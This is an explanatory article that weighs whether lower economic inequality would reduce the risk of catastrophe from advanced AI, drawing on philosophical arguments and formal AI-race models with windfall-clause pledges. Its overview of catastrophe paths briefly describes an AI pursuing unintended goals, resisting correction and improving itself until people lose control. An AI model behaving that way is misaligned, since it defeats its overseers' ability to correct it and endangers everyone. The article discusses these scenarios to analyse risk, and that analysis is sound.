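# Economic inequality and the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI

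## What the claim says and which inequalities it concerns

Economic inequality is the uneven division of income and wealth, within one country or across the world. Economists and philosophers have long debated its effects on health, growth and democracy. A much smaller group of writers asks whether it also affects the chance that advanced artificial intelligence ends in disaster, and some of them think a more equal world would be more likely to survive the technology. In philosophy, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) argue "somewhat speculatively" in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* that inequality could raise the risk of human extinction, with AI as one danger among several. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a related but broader argument that advanced AI may be far more dangerous in an economy that aims at endless growth than in one that aims at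 enough for everybody. That paper is primarily about growth and secondarily about inequality, but both works treat the economy around AI as part of what determines how safe AI is.

Put exactly, the claim compares two futures. In one, inequality stays where it is. In the other it is lower, and nothing else differs except what the lower inequality itself brings about. The claim is true if

P(AI catastrophe, with lower inequality) < P(AI catastrophe, with inequality as it stands).

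Suppose, for illustration, that the right-hand side is 10% and the left-hand side is 9%. The claim is then true, but nine tenths of the danger remains. So a person can accept the claim and still regard inequality as a minor cause, or think that the money would do more good funding a safety laboratory. Schmidt and Juijn likewise ask only about small changes from present levels of inequality, other things equal. They leave open what level of inequality is ideal and whether reducing it is the best way to protect the future.

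The comparison holds everything fixed "except what the lower inequality itself brings about" because if equality made AI safer by improving government, an analyst who held the quality of government fixed would miss that effect. Holding everything else fixed is hard in practice, because whatever lowers inequality can also affect AI risk in other ways. A wealth tax, a stock market crash and a war can all shrink large fortunes. But the crash might also deprive AI companies of investment, and the war might push governments to build AI weapons in a hurry, so the risk could change a lot for reasons that have little to do with equality.

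A correlation would not settle the question either. Researchers can't compare worlds that had an AI catastrophe with worlds that didn't. They can only compare countries or decades on things that plausibly bear on the risk, such as trust or political conflict. If they find more conflict in unequal countries, inequality may have caused it. But bad government may have produced both (a confounder), or the conflict may have blocked the taxes and transfers that would have reduced inequality (reverse causation). Schmidt and Juijn cite work that found a correlation of up to 0.95, depending on the period, between income inequality and party polarisation in the US House of Representatives, and they concede that confounding or reverse causation probably explains at least part of it. Even if inequality did drive polarisation, researchers would still have to show that polarisation makes an AI disaster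 more likely.

### What counts as a catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity could lose its potential even if people survive. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples: a collapse so complete that humanity could never rebuild and lived as foragers, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

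Catastrophic risk is a wider class, which also includes disasters that kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors who could recover. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, suggest the death of 10% of the world's people, about 820 million today, as a rough benchmark. The distinction affects what evidence can show, because inequality might make a disaster deadlier, for instance by leaving poor people without shelter or medicine, but make no difference to whether anybody survives it.

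Inequality is not itself a catastrophe in either sense, but those who make the claim treat it as what Ord calls a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe. Smoking, similarly, is not a disease but raises the risk of several. The standard example in this field is war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that such a war might not threaten humanity's future directly, but could push the combatants to develop or use weapons that do. They also count conditions that weaken humanity's ability to respond to a threat as risk factors.

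An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. Its developers might lose control of it if it pursued goals they never intended and was capable enough to resist correction. People might misuse it, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Rivalry over AI might draw states into war, or automated weapons might escalate a crisis faster than anyone could calm it. In the slowest path, companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer have much influence over how their societies run. Some of these paths need very advanced systems, but others may not. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that AI could do catastrophic damage by destabilising economies and societies well before it matches human intelligence in all areas.

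### Five inequalities

People who write about AI and inequality use "inequality" to mean at least five different things. A policy that reduces one may leave the others unchanged or increase them.

Researchers have studied income inequality within countries the most. For the United States, Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues (2025), in *World Inequality Report 2026*, put the top tenth's share at 47% of national income and the bottom half's at 13%. The average person in the top tenth receives nearly 35 times as much as the average person in the bottom half, a ratio that hardly changed between 2014 and 2024. In the United Kingdom the shares are 36% and 21%, and the ratio is about 17. These figures count income after pensions and unemployment insurance but before income tax. Taxes and transfers narrow the gap by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania, according to the World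 Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of the same report. Schmidt and Juijn are concerned with the after-tax gap, and only in rich countries. People persuaded by their argument would want to reduce that gap for the sake of trust and competent public institutions.

The Gini coefficient is the usual way to summarize such a distribution in one number. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything (some authors use a scale from 0 to 1). Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it with two strangers who compare incomes. The Gini is the expected gap between their incomes, divided by twice the average income. If one has $75 and the other $25, the gap is $50, twice the average is $100, and the Gini is 50. A split of $60 and $40 gives 20. For a whole country, statisticians average the gap over all pairs of people. The World Bank calls inequality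 high when the Gini is above 40. *The World Bank's New Inequality Indicator* (Haddad, Mahler and colleagues, 2024) counted 52 such countries out of 169, down from 77 at the start of the millennium.

The Gini is a poor guide to the second inequality, wealth at the very top. It responds more to changes in the middle of a distribution than at the extremes, and Haddad and colleagues warn that the household surveys behind their figures miss part of what the rich receive. Testing the claim with Gini coefficients of income therefore reveals something about ordinary incomes but little about billionaires. Wealth (what people own, minus their debts) is also far more unequal than income. According to *Global Economic Inequality*, the opening chapter of the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report, the richest tenth of the world's adults own three quarters of all personal wealth, the top 1% own 37%, and the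 bottom half own 2%. In the United States, the top 1% own 35% and the bottom half about 1%. The richest 0.001% of the world's adults, some 56,000 people, now hold over 6% of its wealth, up from just under 4% in 1995 and three times what the poorest half holds.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2025) argues in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future* that extreme wealth should be reduced for the sake of ecologically sustainable development. Someone worried about AI could want the same thing because people with large private fortunes can decide which systems companies build and how fast.

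A third gap is between countries. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the average person in North America and Oceania has about thirteen times the income of the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa, even after adjusting for price differences. Governments of poorer countries want this gap reduced. Anyone who hopes for a global agreement on AI might want the same, since stark gaps could make poorer countries less willing to cooperate with richer ones, as Schmidt and Juijn suggest.

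Global income shares combine the gap between countries with the gaps inside them. The World Inequality Lab treats the world as a single country when it reports that the top tenth of adults receive 53% of all income and the bottom half 8%. From 1980 to 2025, the incomes of the bottom half grew by 1.8% a year and those of the top tenth by 1.2%, but the incomes of the richest 0.1% grew faster than either. Global inequality therefore fell over those decades if the bottom half is compared with the top tenth, and rose if it is compared with the richest 0.1%.

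The remaining two inequalities do not appear in national accounts. One is the gap in capability between the leading AI developer and the next company or state. This gap need not match differences in wealth, since a rich company can lag behind a smaller one. Trailing developers and regulators worried about monopoly might want the gap narrowed, but some people concerned with safety would prefer a wide one, because they hope a developer with a secure lead would take more care.

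The other inequality is the split between the winner and the losers of an AI race. It is an inequality in what people expect, and it can be large where present inequality is small. Two equally rich companies might each believe that whoever builds the most powerful system first will take the whole market and leave the other with nothing. But two very unequal companies could have signed a contract to divide the profits. Prize sharing is any arrangement that gives the losers or the public part of the winner's gains. Its advocates want to reduce the split between winner and losers so that coming second is less of a disaster.

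A claim that inequality raises or lowers AI risk therefore needs to specify which inequality it means, because measures that reduce inequality can affect the risk in different ways. A higher income tax in the United States would narrow income inequality there but leave the gap between the leading AI developers roughly unchanged. A law that forced the leading company to hand its best models to competitors might reduce some fortunes, but it would also close the capability gap, which the formal models of AI races give reasons to worry about. Schmidt and Juijn note that even growth in poor countries, which hardly anyone opposes, could increase the number of states able to afford destructive technology.

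### The proposed routes

Most writing on AI and inequality treats inequality as an effect of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, includes concentrated power and increased inequality among the harms that AI may cause, and it treats competitive racing between developers as a separate risk. The claim examined here is that inequality also raises the risk of catastrophe from AI, and its supporters have proposed four routes by which it could do so.

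The claim is that inequality could raise the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI in four ways. First, the more the winner of a race between developers stands to gain over the losers, the stronger each developer's reason to release a system before it is safe. Second, inequality may erode public trust and encourage elite capture, in which a rich or powerful minority bends public institutions towards its own interests, until governments can no longer restrain developers. Third, the owners and executives who would gain most from a successful gamble on advanced AI may accept a danger that falls on everyone else too. Fourth, AI itself widens inequality by replacing workers and enriching the owners of machines, which strengthens the other three effects.

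Some writers who are not mainly concerned with extinction support the first half of that loop. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that they could displace labour, concentrate wealth within and between countries, and consolidate political power. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, takes up the economist Thomas Piketty's thesis that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks this was probably wrong about the past, when extra capital lost value without workers to use it, as a hammer does with no one to hold it. Machines that can work without people would remove that limit, so Trammell expects Piketty to be right about the future.

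## The philosophical case that equality lowers extinction risk

Philosophers have worked out the route through public trust and elite capture in more detail than the other three. Schmidt and Juijn circulated a working paper on it in May 2021 and published the final version two years later. They ask how inequality affects people's lives, now and in the future, and set aside whether it is unfair. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a large income gap in itself could therefore accept their conclusion.

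They judge policies by a principle they call Instrumentalism, which holds that a government has strong reason to choose whichever of two policies has the higher expected total of wellbeing over a given period. This reason is "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations may outweigh it. Because the principle adds up wellbeing across people, a long future full of good lives counts for far more than a short one, and extinction would be an enormous loss. They apply the principle to small reductions in after-tax inequality in rich countries.

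### Three time horizons

Equality could help people now but harm their descendants, for instance by slowing economic growth, so the principle has to be applied over more than one period. In the draft, Schmidt and Juijn defined three periods using discount rates, which set how much less wellbeing counts the further in the future it occurs. At a rate r, wellbeing t years from now counts e^(−rt) times as much as wellbeing today. In the published version, they used time spans instead and said that discounting would not affect the argument.

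| Horizon | Discount rate (draft) | Weight of wellbeing in 50 years | Weight in 500 years | Time span (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 0.08 | almost 0 | next 50 years |
| Medium | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.37 | next 500 to 1,000 years |
| Long | 0% | 1 | 1 | the whole future |

The short-term case for equality relies on the familiar point that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Surveys suggest that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whether the income goes from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000. The second doubling costs eight times as much, so moving money from richer to poorer households should raise total life satisfaction.

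Over the medium term, Schmidt and Juijn expect an income gap to perpetuate itself, since people who get rich also gain influence over the laws that determine who gets rich next. The main objection to their case over this period is that equality might slow economic growth. The economist Tyler Cowen holds that growth should come first because it compounds over centuries, and if equality slowed it, the losses could far outweigh the short-term gains. They answer that in rich countries equality is somewhat more likely to speed up growth than to slow it.

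They bring in extinction only at the long horizon, where it dominates the sum. This is a little odd for AI, because a catastrophe in the next fifty years would kill people alive today and so would count heavily even at a discount rate of 5%. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against extinction would pass the ordinary cost-benefit tests that rich countries use, even if only living people counted. So even readers who care little about the far future have reason to ask whether inequality makes extinction more likely.

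### From the income gap to extinction

Schmidt and Juijn discuss four long-term routes: climate change, institutions and conflict, "differential progress", and growth. They think inequality raises rich countries' emissions, and that a hotter climate would lead to more fights over water and more political instability. That could matter for AI if it led to war, but otherwise the climate route has little to do with AI.

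Institutions matter more. Protection against extinction is mostly a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay, and markets supply too little of it. Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against infections in general, while washing your hands or getting a flu shot wards off only particular ones. They think inequality weakens institutions through elite capture and a loss of trust. For example, a regulator that inspected AI companies would need independence from those companies, which elite capture would threaten, and some public goodwill, which would be at risk if people distrusted institutions.

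They also expect inequality to increase political polarisation, which would then increase conflict within and between countries. Conflict makes states more likely to use dangerous weapons on purpose, and arms races make them more likely to cause a disaster by accident. Schmidt and Juijn say arms races also raise the risk that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of people, will be launched.

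AI is Schmidt and Juijn's main example of differential progress, the idea that a society's wisdom should keep pace with its technology. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they imagine AI systems that become better than people at designing AI and then improve themselves so fast that people lose control. A society would need its institutions and values in order before that happened. Schmidt and Juijn wrote in the draft that such a scenario was "still some time away", and added "or not" in the published version.

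Keeping a country's income gap small requires a public morality of solidarity and also strengthens it. People used to thinking that way might extend their concern to foreigners and future generations. Schmidt and Juijn also speculate that better safety nets would let more people study the humanities and social sciences, which pay badly but may help a society understand what it is doing.

In a note they concede that the point about solidarity departs from their rule of holding other things equal, because it brings in the norms that sustain equality as well as equality itself. If a government narrowed the income gap through a technical change to the tax code that hardly any voter noticed, there would be little reason to expect solidarity to rise, at least for a long time. And if solidarity produces both equal incomes and careful use of technology, it is a confounder, and narrowing the gap by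 other means would not make anybody more careful.

Equality could instead raise extinction risk if it speeds up growth and growth speeds up dangerous technology, because there would be less time to make that technology safe. But richer societies can also spend more on safety, and people in a growing economy have more to gain from cooperating than from fighting over a fixed amount. Schmidt and Juijn do not settle which effect is larger, but they point out that dangerous technologies can advance faster even as economic growth slows. For example, an arms race between the United States and China might cut trade and slow both economies while speeding up their weapons programmes.

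### Counting routes and weighing them

Schmidt and Juijn conclude that several mechanisms favour equality, that only the one through growth is uncertain, and that people who care about the long-term future should therefore support reducing inequality. In the draft, they added that it seems rational to assign a lower probability to existential catastrophe if inequality is lower. That sentence is almost exactly the claim at issue here, but they cut it before publication. The change is mostly one of emphasis, since they still argue in the published version that less inequality is more likely to decrease existential risk than to increase it.

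Counting the routes does not establish this. Suppose that three routes each lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, while a fourth, through growth, could raise or lower it by a full point. If both effects of growth are equally likely, that route contributes nothing in expectation, and equality lowers the risk by 0.3 points. But if there is a 70% chance that the growth route raises the risk, it adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points in expectation, and equality raises the risk by 0.1 points overall, even though three of the four routes lower it.

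Schmidt and Juijn could defend their argument better than they do. The growth route has two uncertain links, one from equality to growth and one from growth to danger. Suppose each link has a 60% chance of pointing in the dangerous direction and a 40% chance of pointing in the other, with equally large effects either way. The expected effect is then (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04, or 4%, of what it would be if both links were certain. In the example, that is 0.04 points, which is too small to cancel the other three. Schmidt and Juijn are themselves about that unsure of both links. They also have the impression that most people who worry about the far future mildly favour growth, and if those people are right, this route might even help their case.

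A bigger problem is that the favourable routes overlap. Underfunded public goods, conflict and a lack of collective wisdom all depend largely on the same claim, that income gaps make people less trusting and cooperative. If the three routes were independent and each had a 70% chance of being real, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one was real, but if all three depend on the same claim, that chance stays at 70%. Elite capture is partly separate, because a rich minority can buy influence even where people trust each other. With climate set aside, the case that equality lowers extinction risk from AI therefore rests on roughly two considerations, trust and elite capture.

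Equality may also affect extinction risk in ways that nobody has listed. Schmidt and Juijn treat good institutions as useful against any danger, but a trusted and competent government would also be good at running a crash programme to build powerful AI before a rival did. Their argument therefore justifies leaning towards the claim that equality lowers extinction risk, but it gives no idea of how large the effect is.

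Schmidt and Juijn leave open whether reducing inequality is the most effective measure. They also do not specify how to reduce it, which they call "a serious limitation", since a tax, a minimum wage and a school programme could have very different side effects.

They claim that the argument should carry weight under most moral theories. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who gave property rights great weight, left open whether a government could override rights to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". The argument fits less neatly with the view that inequality is bad wherever it occurs. Admitting low-skilled migrants, for example, can reduce global inequality while increasing inequality in the country that admits them.

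### Donors, patience, large projects and prediction

Philosophers do not seem to have published a detailed reply to Schmidt and Juijn since 2023. Schmidt and Barrett restate the argument and contrast it with Cowen's view that economic equality is mostly irrelevant to the long-term future, but Schmidt co-wrote both works. Schmidt and Juijn raised several of the main objections themselves.

Wealthy donors pay for a significant part of the research on extinction risk, so a more equal society might do less of it. Schmidt and Juijn reply that their proposal would narrow income gaps only modestly, leaving plenty of large fortunes, and that donors can fund research without controlling public institutions. This reply depends on the proposal being so modest, so it would not help someone who, like Robeyns, wants to reduce extreme wealth itself. They would have to argue that governments or smaller donors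 would replace the money, or that the loss was worth accepting.

Rich people may also be more patient than poor people and give more weight to benefits that arrive late, so a government under their influence might take better care of the future. Schmidt and Juijn replied in the draft that influence over policy would have to be steady and coordinated over many years to have this effect, whereas lobbyists usually act on short-lived opportunities. In the published version, they added that waiting a decade for a good return on your own investment is different from caring about people in the far future.

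They think elite capture would more likely do harm than good. Oil and weapons companies are well organised and lobby for their near-term interests, and shareholders often press executives for quick results. A society that handed power to an elite it believed was enlightened might also be unable to take that power back if it turned out to be wrong.

Patience might not even favour caution with AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and could greatly extend human lives. People who care a lot about their own long-term survival may want such a system to arrive while they are alive to benefit. An elderly billionaire who hoped to live for centuries would be very patient in the economist's sense but could still want AI developed quickly.

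Another objection is that protecting humanity sometimes takes a lot of money in one place. If the world's wealth were spread equally and astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, it could be hard to get enough people to pool their shares in time. But governments exist partly to solve this problem, and a country can have both a narrow gap in after-tax incomes and a large public budget. Narrowing the gap usually requires a state that is good at collecting taxes, though a state that redistributes money well may still plan badly for disasters. Concentrated money also pays for the data centres where companies train the most powerful AI systems, so it helps create the danger as well as fund protection from it.

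The last objection is that nobody can foresee effects on the far future. Even helping someone across the street could change the course of history. Schmidt and Juijn answer that when nothing suggests the unforeseen effects are more likely to be good than bad, a person can treat them as cancelling out. But this answer doesn't cover inequality, where there are definite considerations on both sides, such as better institutions on one and faster technology on the other, and no agreed way to compare them. Schmidt and Juijn also note that experiments on human extinction would be unlikely to get ethics approval. When evidence is thin, they propose using all of it and giving the weaker parts less weight.

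Because extinction is permanent, the forecasting problem is easier: an analyst only has to predict whether a policy changes the chance of extinction, and for AI that may mean looking ahead a few decades. The value of a safer century is harder to estimate. Schmidt and Barrett point out that the case for very long-term benefits arguably depends on the controversial assumption that the danger will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next century or so.

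Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive nine more centuries (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Greater equality would add a tenth of a century if it cut the risk to 9% in this century only, but about 1.1 centuries, eleven times as much, if it did so in every century. Schmidt and Barrett stress that institutions tend to persist, so a lasting reform might achieve some of the larger gain, but a tax change that the next government reversed would not.

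### Fairness between countries and a say over risk

In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones (2023) approaches the subject from the perspective of global justice. The title refers to researchers' habit of looking for the causes of catastrophe in accidents and malicious individuals. Jones thinks researchers misunderstand the risks if they ignore who causes them, who suffers from them and who profits.

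The main example is climate change. From 1751 to 2017 the United States produced about 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the whole of Africa about 3%. Yet poorer countries are generally more vulnerable to the damage and have less money to protect themselves. Jones argues that rich countries played down this unfairness in negotiations and poorer countries would not accept terms that held back their development, which led to thirty years of disagreement. Governments could avoid repeating this with newer dangers if they dealt with fairness from the start. Jones says researchers still need to study the connection between inequality and extinction risk in several areas, including AI.

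Schmidt and Juijn mostly leave out inequality between countries, which is central for Jones. Jones also cares about responsibility for past harm, and about catastrophes that fall short of extinction. A higher income tax in the Netherlands would satisfy Schmidt and Juijn, but it would not help Bangladesh trust an agreement written in Washington.

The comparison with climate has limits. A climate agreement needs almost every country because almost every country burns fossil fuels, but only a few companies in a few countries build the most powerful AI systems. A treaty among those few countries could achieve a lot even if poorer ones stayed out. The poorer countries' consent would matter more if developers could escape the rules by moving there.

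In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue for a different kind of equality, an equal say over which risks humanity takes. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which values the future mainly for the huge number of happy, technologically enhanced beings it could contain. They think few people share these values, and that multiplying enormous future benefits by tiny, uncertain probabilities is a poor guide to policy. Schmidt and Juijn's argument does not depend on enhanced beings, but they add up wellbeing across the whole future and reason from its expected value, so the criticism applies to part of their method.

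The two pairs of authors agree on another point. Cremer and Kemp think it naive to ask whether each danger could kill everyone by itself. They would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible pathway. That approach can include risk factors such as inequality.

Cremer and Kemp argue for putting decisions about risk to a wide public because everyone's future is at stake. They cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than groups of more able but more similar people. They also see democracy as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to accept a danger that could kill a large share of them.

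The fail-safe argument also needs the premise that a small elite expects to gain more than the public, believes the danger is smaller, or cares less about other people. Otherwise it is unclear why the elite would take risks that the public would refuse, since an AI catastrophe could kill executives and presidents too. The argument is also weaker across borders, since voters in one country may accept a risk for fear that a rival will take it first.

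Cremer and Kemp warn that efforts to prevent extinction can themselves concentrate power, a risk Schmidt and Juijn do not discuss. In the United States, the threat of sudden nuclear war became the justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Fear of AI could similarly lead to emergency powers or mass surveillance. Inequality of power might then grow regardless of what happened to incomes.

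Equal income and equal say can also exist without each other. A dictator could keep everyone's income the same, and a country with very unequal incomes could let a randomly chosen citizens' assembly decide whether to pause AI development. Schmidt and Juijn want a smaller income gap partly because they expect it to improve institutions, while Cremer and Kemp would change the institutions directly.

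### Sharing the gains from AI

Other arguments concern the wealth that AI may create. Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for spreading it widely. The first is fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger from superintelligence, so she should also receive a share of the benefits if it goes well.

The second is insurance. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a guaranteed modest share to a small chance of a gigantic one. Bostrom and colleagues think most people feel the same way about power, and would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power.

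The third is that generosity could become very cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size in 2017, 5% of its output would be enough to give every person alive in 2018 $40,000 a year. Someone who opposes a basic income today because of its cost might support it then.

A promise to share the prize could also make AI development less dangerous. If two governments each expected a good share whoever won, they would have less reason to cut corners on safety or attack each other's laboratories. Schmidt and Juijn consider only the incomes people have now, not this expected split between winner and losers.

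*Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (Conn, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who drew a broader connection between inequality and AI safety. He expected people in violent and unequal societies to be much more likely to misuse AI or use it irresponsibly, and added, "Making AI beneficial for all is very central to the safety question." His first claim, like Schmidt and Juijn's argument, is about the condition of society when the technology arrives, while his second is about who benefits from it afterwards. Bengio did not explain in the interview how either would work, so although his comments show that a leading researcher took the idea seriously, they are weaker evidence that it is true.

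A promise to share also has to be believable. The winner of a race to superintelligence might be so powerful that nobody could force it to share, and a rival who suspected this would have almost as much reason to hurry as before. An agreement that took effect before anyone knew the winner, and that had already placed some of the money or control with a neutral party, would be harder to break than a promise to share later.

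## Models of AI races: sharing the prize and closing the gap

Economists and philosophers have used formal models to work out whether rival developers would take more care if they expected to share the prize, and what happens when the capability gap between them narrows. In these models, developers want to finish first, know that haste is dangerous, and would suffer from a disaster whoever caused it.

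### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

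Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Enmity roughly measures the gap between winner and losers that sharing the prize would narrow, but it can also be high for reasons that have little to do with money, such as distrust of a rival's government.

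Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing the race. If it chooses s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

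s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e when the gap is smaller than e, and complete safety otherwise.

If e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.3 to the second team, while losing would be worth 0.1.

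Both teams would prefer a completely safe race that the leader won. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1, and the second team's from 0.05 to 0.2. But the second team could then get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety and winning, so the leader can't count on it to keep the race safe.

### Adding a pledge to share the prize

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added a windfall clause to this model. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed such clauses in 2020, mainly for fairness, and the 2021 paper tested whether they would also make a race safer.

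Let τ be the share of the prize that every firm pledges to give away if it wins. Let w be how bad a firm finds the donation compared with a disaster, on the same scale as e. If w is 0, the firm likes the donation as much as keeping the money. If w is 1, it would as soon have the disaster. The clause then multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

With half the prize pledged (τ = 0.5) and w = 0.2, winning is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, a little less than before. Losing safely is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 without the pledge. The loser's payoff therefore rises from a fifth of the winner's to more than half. Enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, the leader raises its safety to 0.45, and the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 55%.

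A wider gap helps too. If Δ doubles to 0.4 and nobody pledges anything, the risk is 50%.

| Capability gap | No pledge | Half the prize pledged | About 79% pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 55% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 10% | 0% |

In this model, a more equal prize lowers the risk but more equal capability raises it, so a government that promoted both could leave the risk roughly unchanged. If it persuaded two firms to pledge half the prize, and also made the leader hand over enough technology to cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk would go from 75% to 77.5%.

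A firm can gain by signing. In the example, pledging half the prize raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.41, because the leader gives up a tenth of the value of winning and becomes much less likely to cause a disaster. With 79% pledged, its payoff is 0.84. Bova and colleagues show that when firms know each other's capabilities, the smallest pledge that guarantees complete safety is also the one the leader prefers, unless the leader strongly dislikes the donation (w above 0.8 in the example). They suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit from a safer race without pledging part of its own prize.

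A leader whose gap is already as large as e has no such reason to sign, because it is completely safe anyway and a pledge would only cost it money. This is a reason to get signatures early, before anyone has a secure lead. Firms that don't yet know who will lead also have more reason to sign when the race is dangerous, because they have more to gain from calming it.

### More racers and more information

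The result for a known gap can be averaged over many possible races. If each of n teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With e = 0.8 and μ = 0.6, two teams have an average gap of 0.2 and an average risk of 75%, as in the example. The risk rises to 81% with three teams and 87.5% with five, because more teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. If all the teams pledge half the prize on the same terms as before, the risk is about 56% with two teams, 66% with three and 78% with five. Five teams with the pledge are therefore slightly more dangerous than two without it.

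Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams knew nothing about any team's capability, including their own, the average risk would be 62.5%. When each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that sees no need to take risks.

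*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms in the model, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

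They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stays out will still suffer if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The cutoff matters for proposals to restrain the industry by limiting its resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the cutoff. With only a few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That would make the industry more concentrated, which is the opposite of what most people worried about inequality would want.

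### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

People often assume that developers would hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it could make no difference at all. Two players each have the option of deploying AGI. V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the probability that it is safe, and D is what a catastrophe would cost each player. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

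- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

For example, let π be 0.5, I be 10 and D be 100, and let the winner take everything. Each player prefers going first to coming second once V exceeds 20, but expects to profit from deploying only once V exceeds 120. If V is 60, going first has an expected payoff of −30 and coming second has one of −50, so both players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If D were 1,000, the players would still start racing at 20, but the region would extend to 1,020.

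When the prize is split equally (S = 0.5), deploying first earns the same half share as coming second and also costs I, so neither player gains by deploying before the other. Each can then consider whether deployment is worth the danger. A slightly smaller share, about 45% with these numbers, is enough to stop the players from deploying before doing so benefits them jointly. An equal split may delay AGI beyond that point, which Tan regards as a useful margin of safety.

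The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would have more time for safety research and π would rise, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found in 2025 that cooperation could be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeded the advantage of being first. Their players were deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan's are already in one.

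An equal split also wouldn't help much if each player thought its own AI was safer than its rival's. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". Suppose each believes that its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and the other's only 50%. Going first then appears to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which is enough to offset the cost of deployment in the example. Each player would therefore want to go first at any positive V, even with an equal split. Leaders of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way, so this motive could seriously limit what prize sharing can do.

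### How much faster do rivals go?

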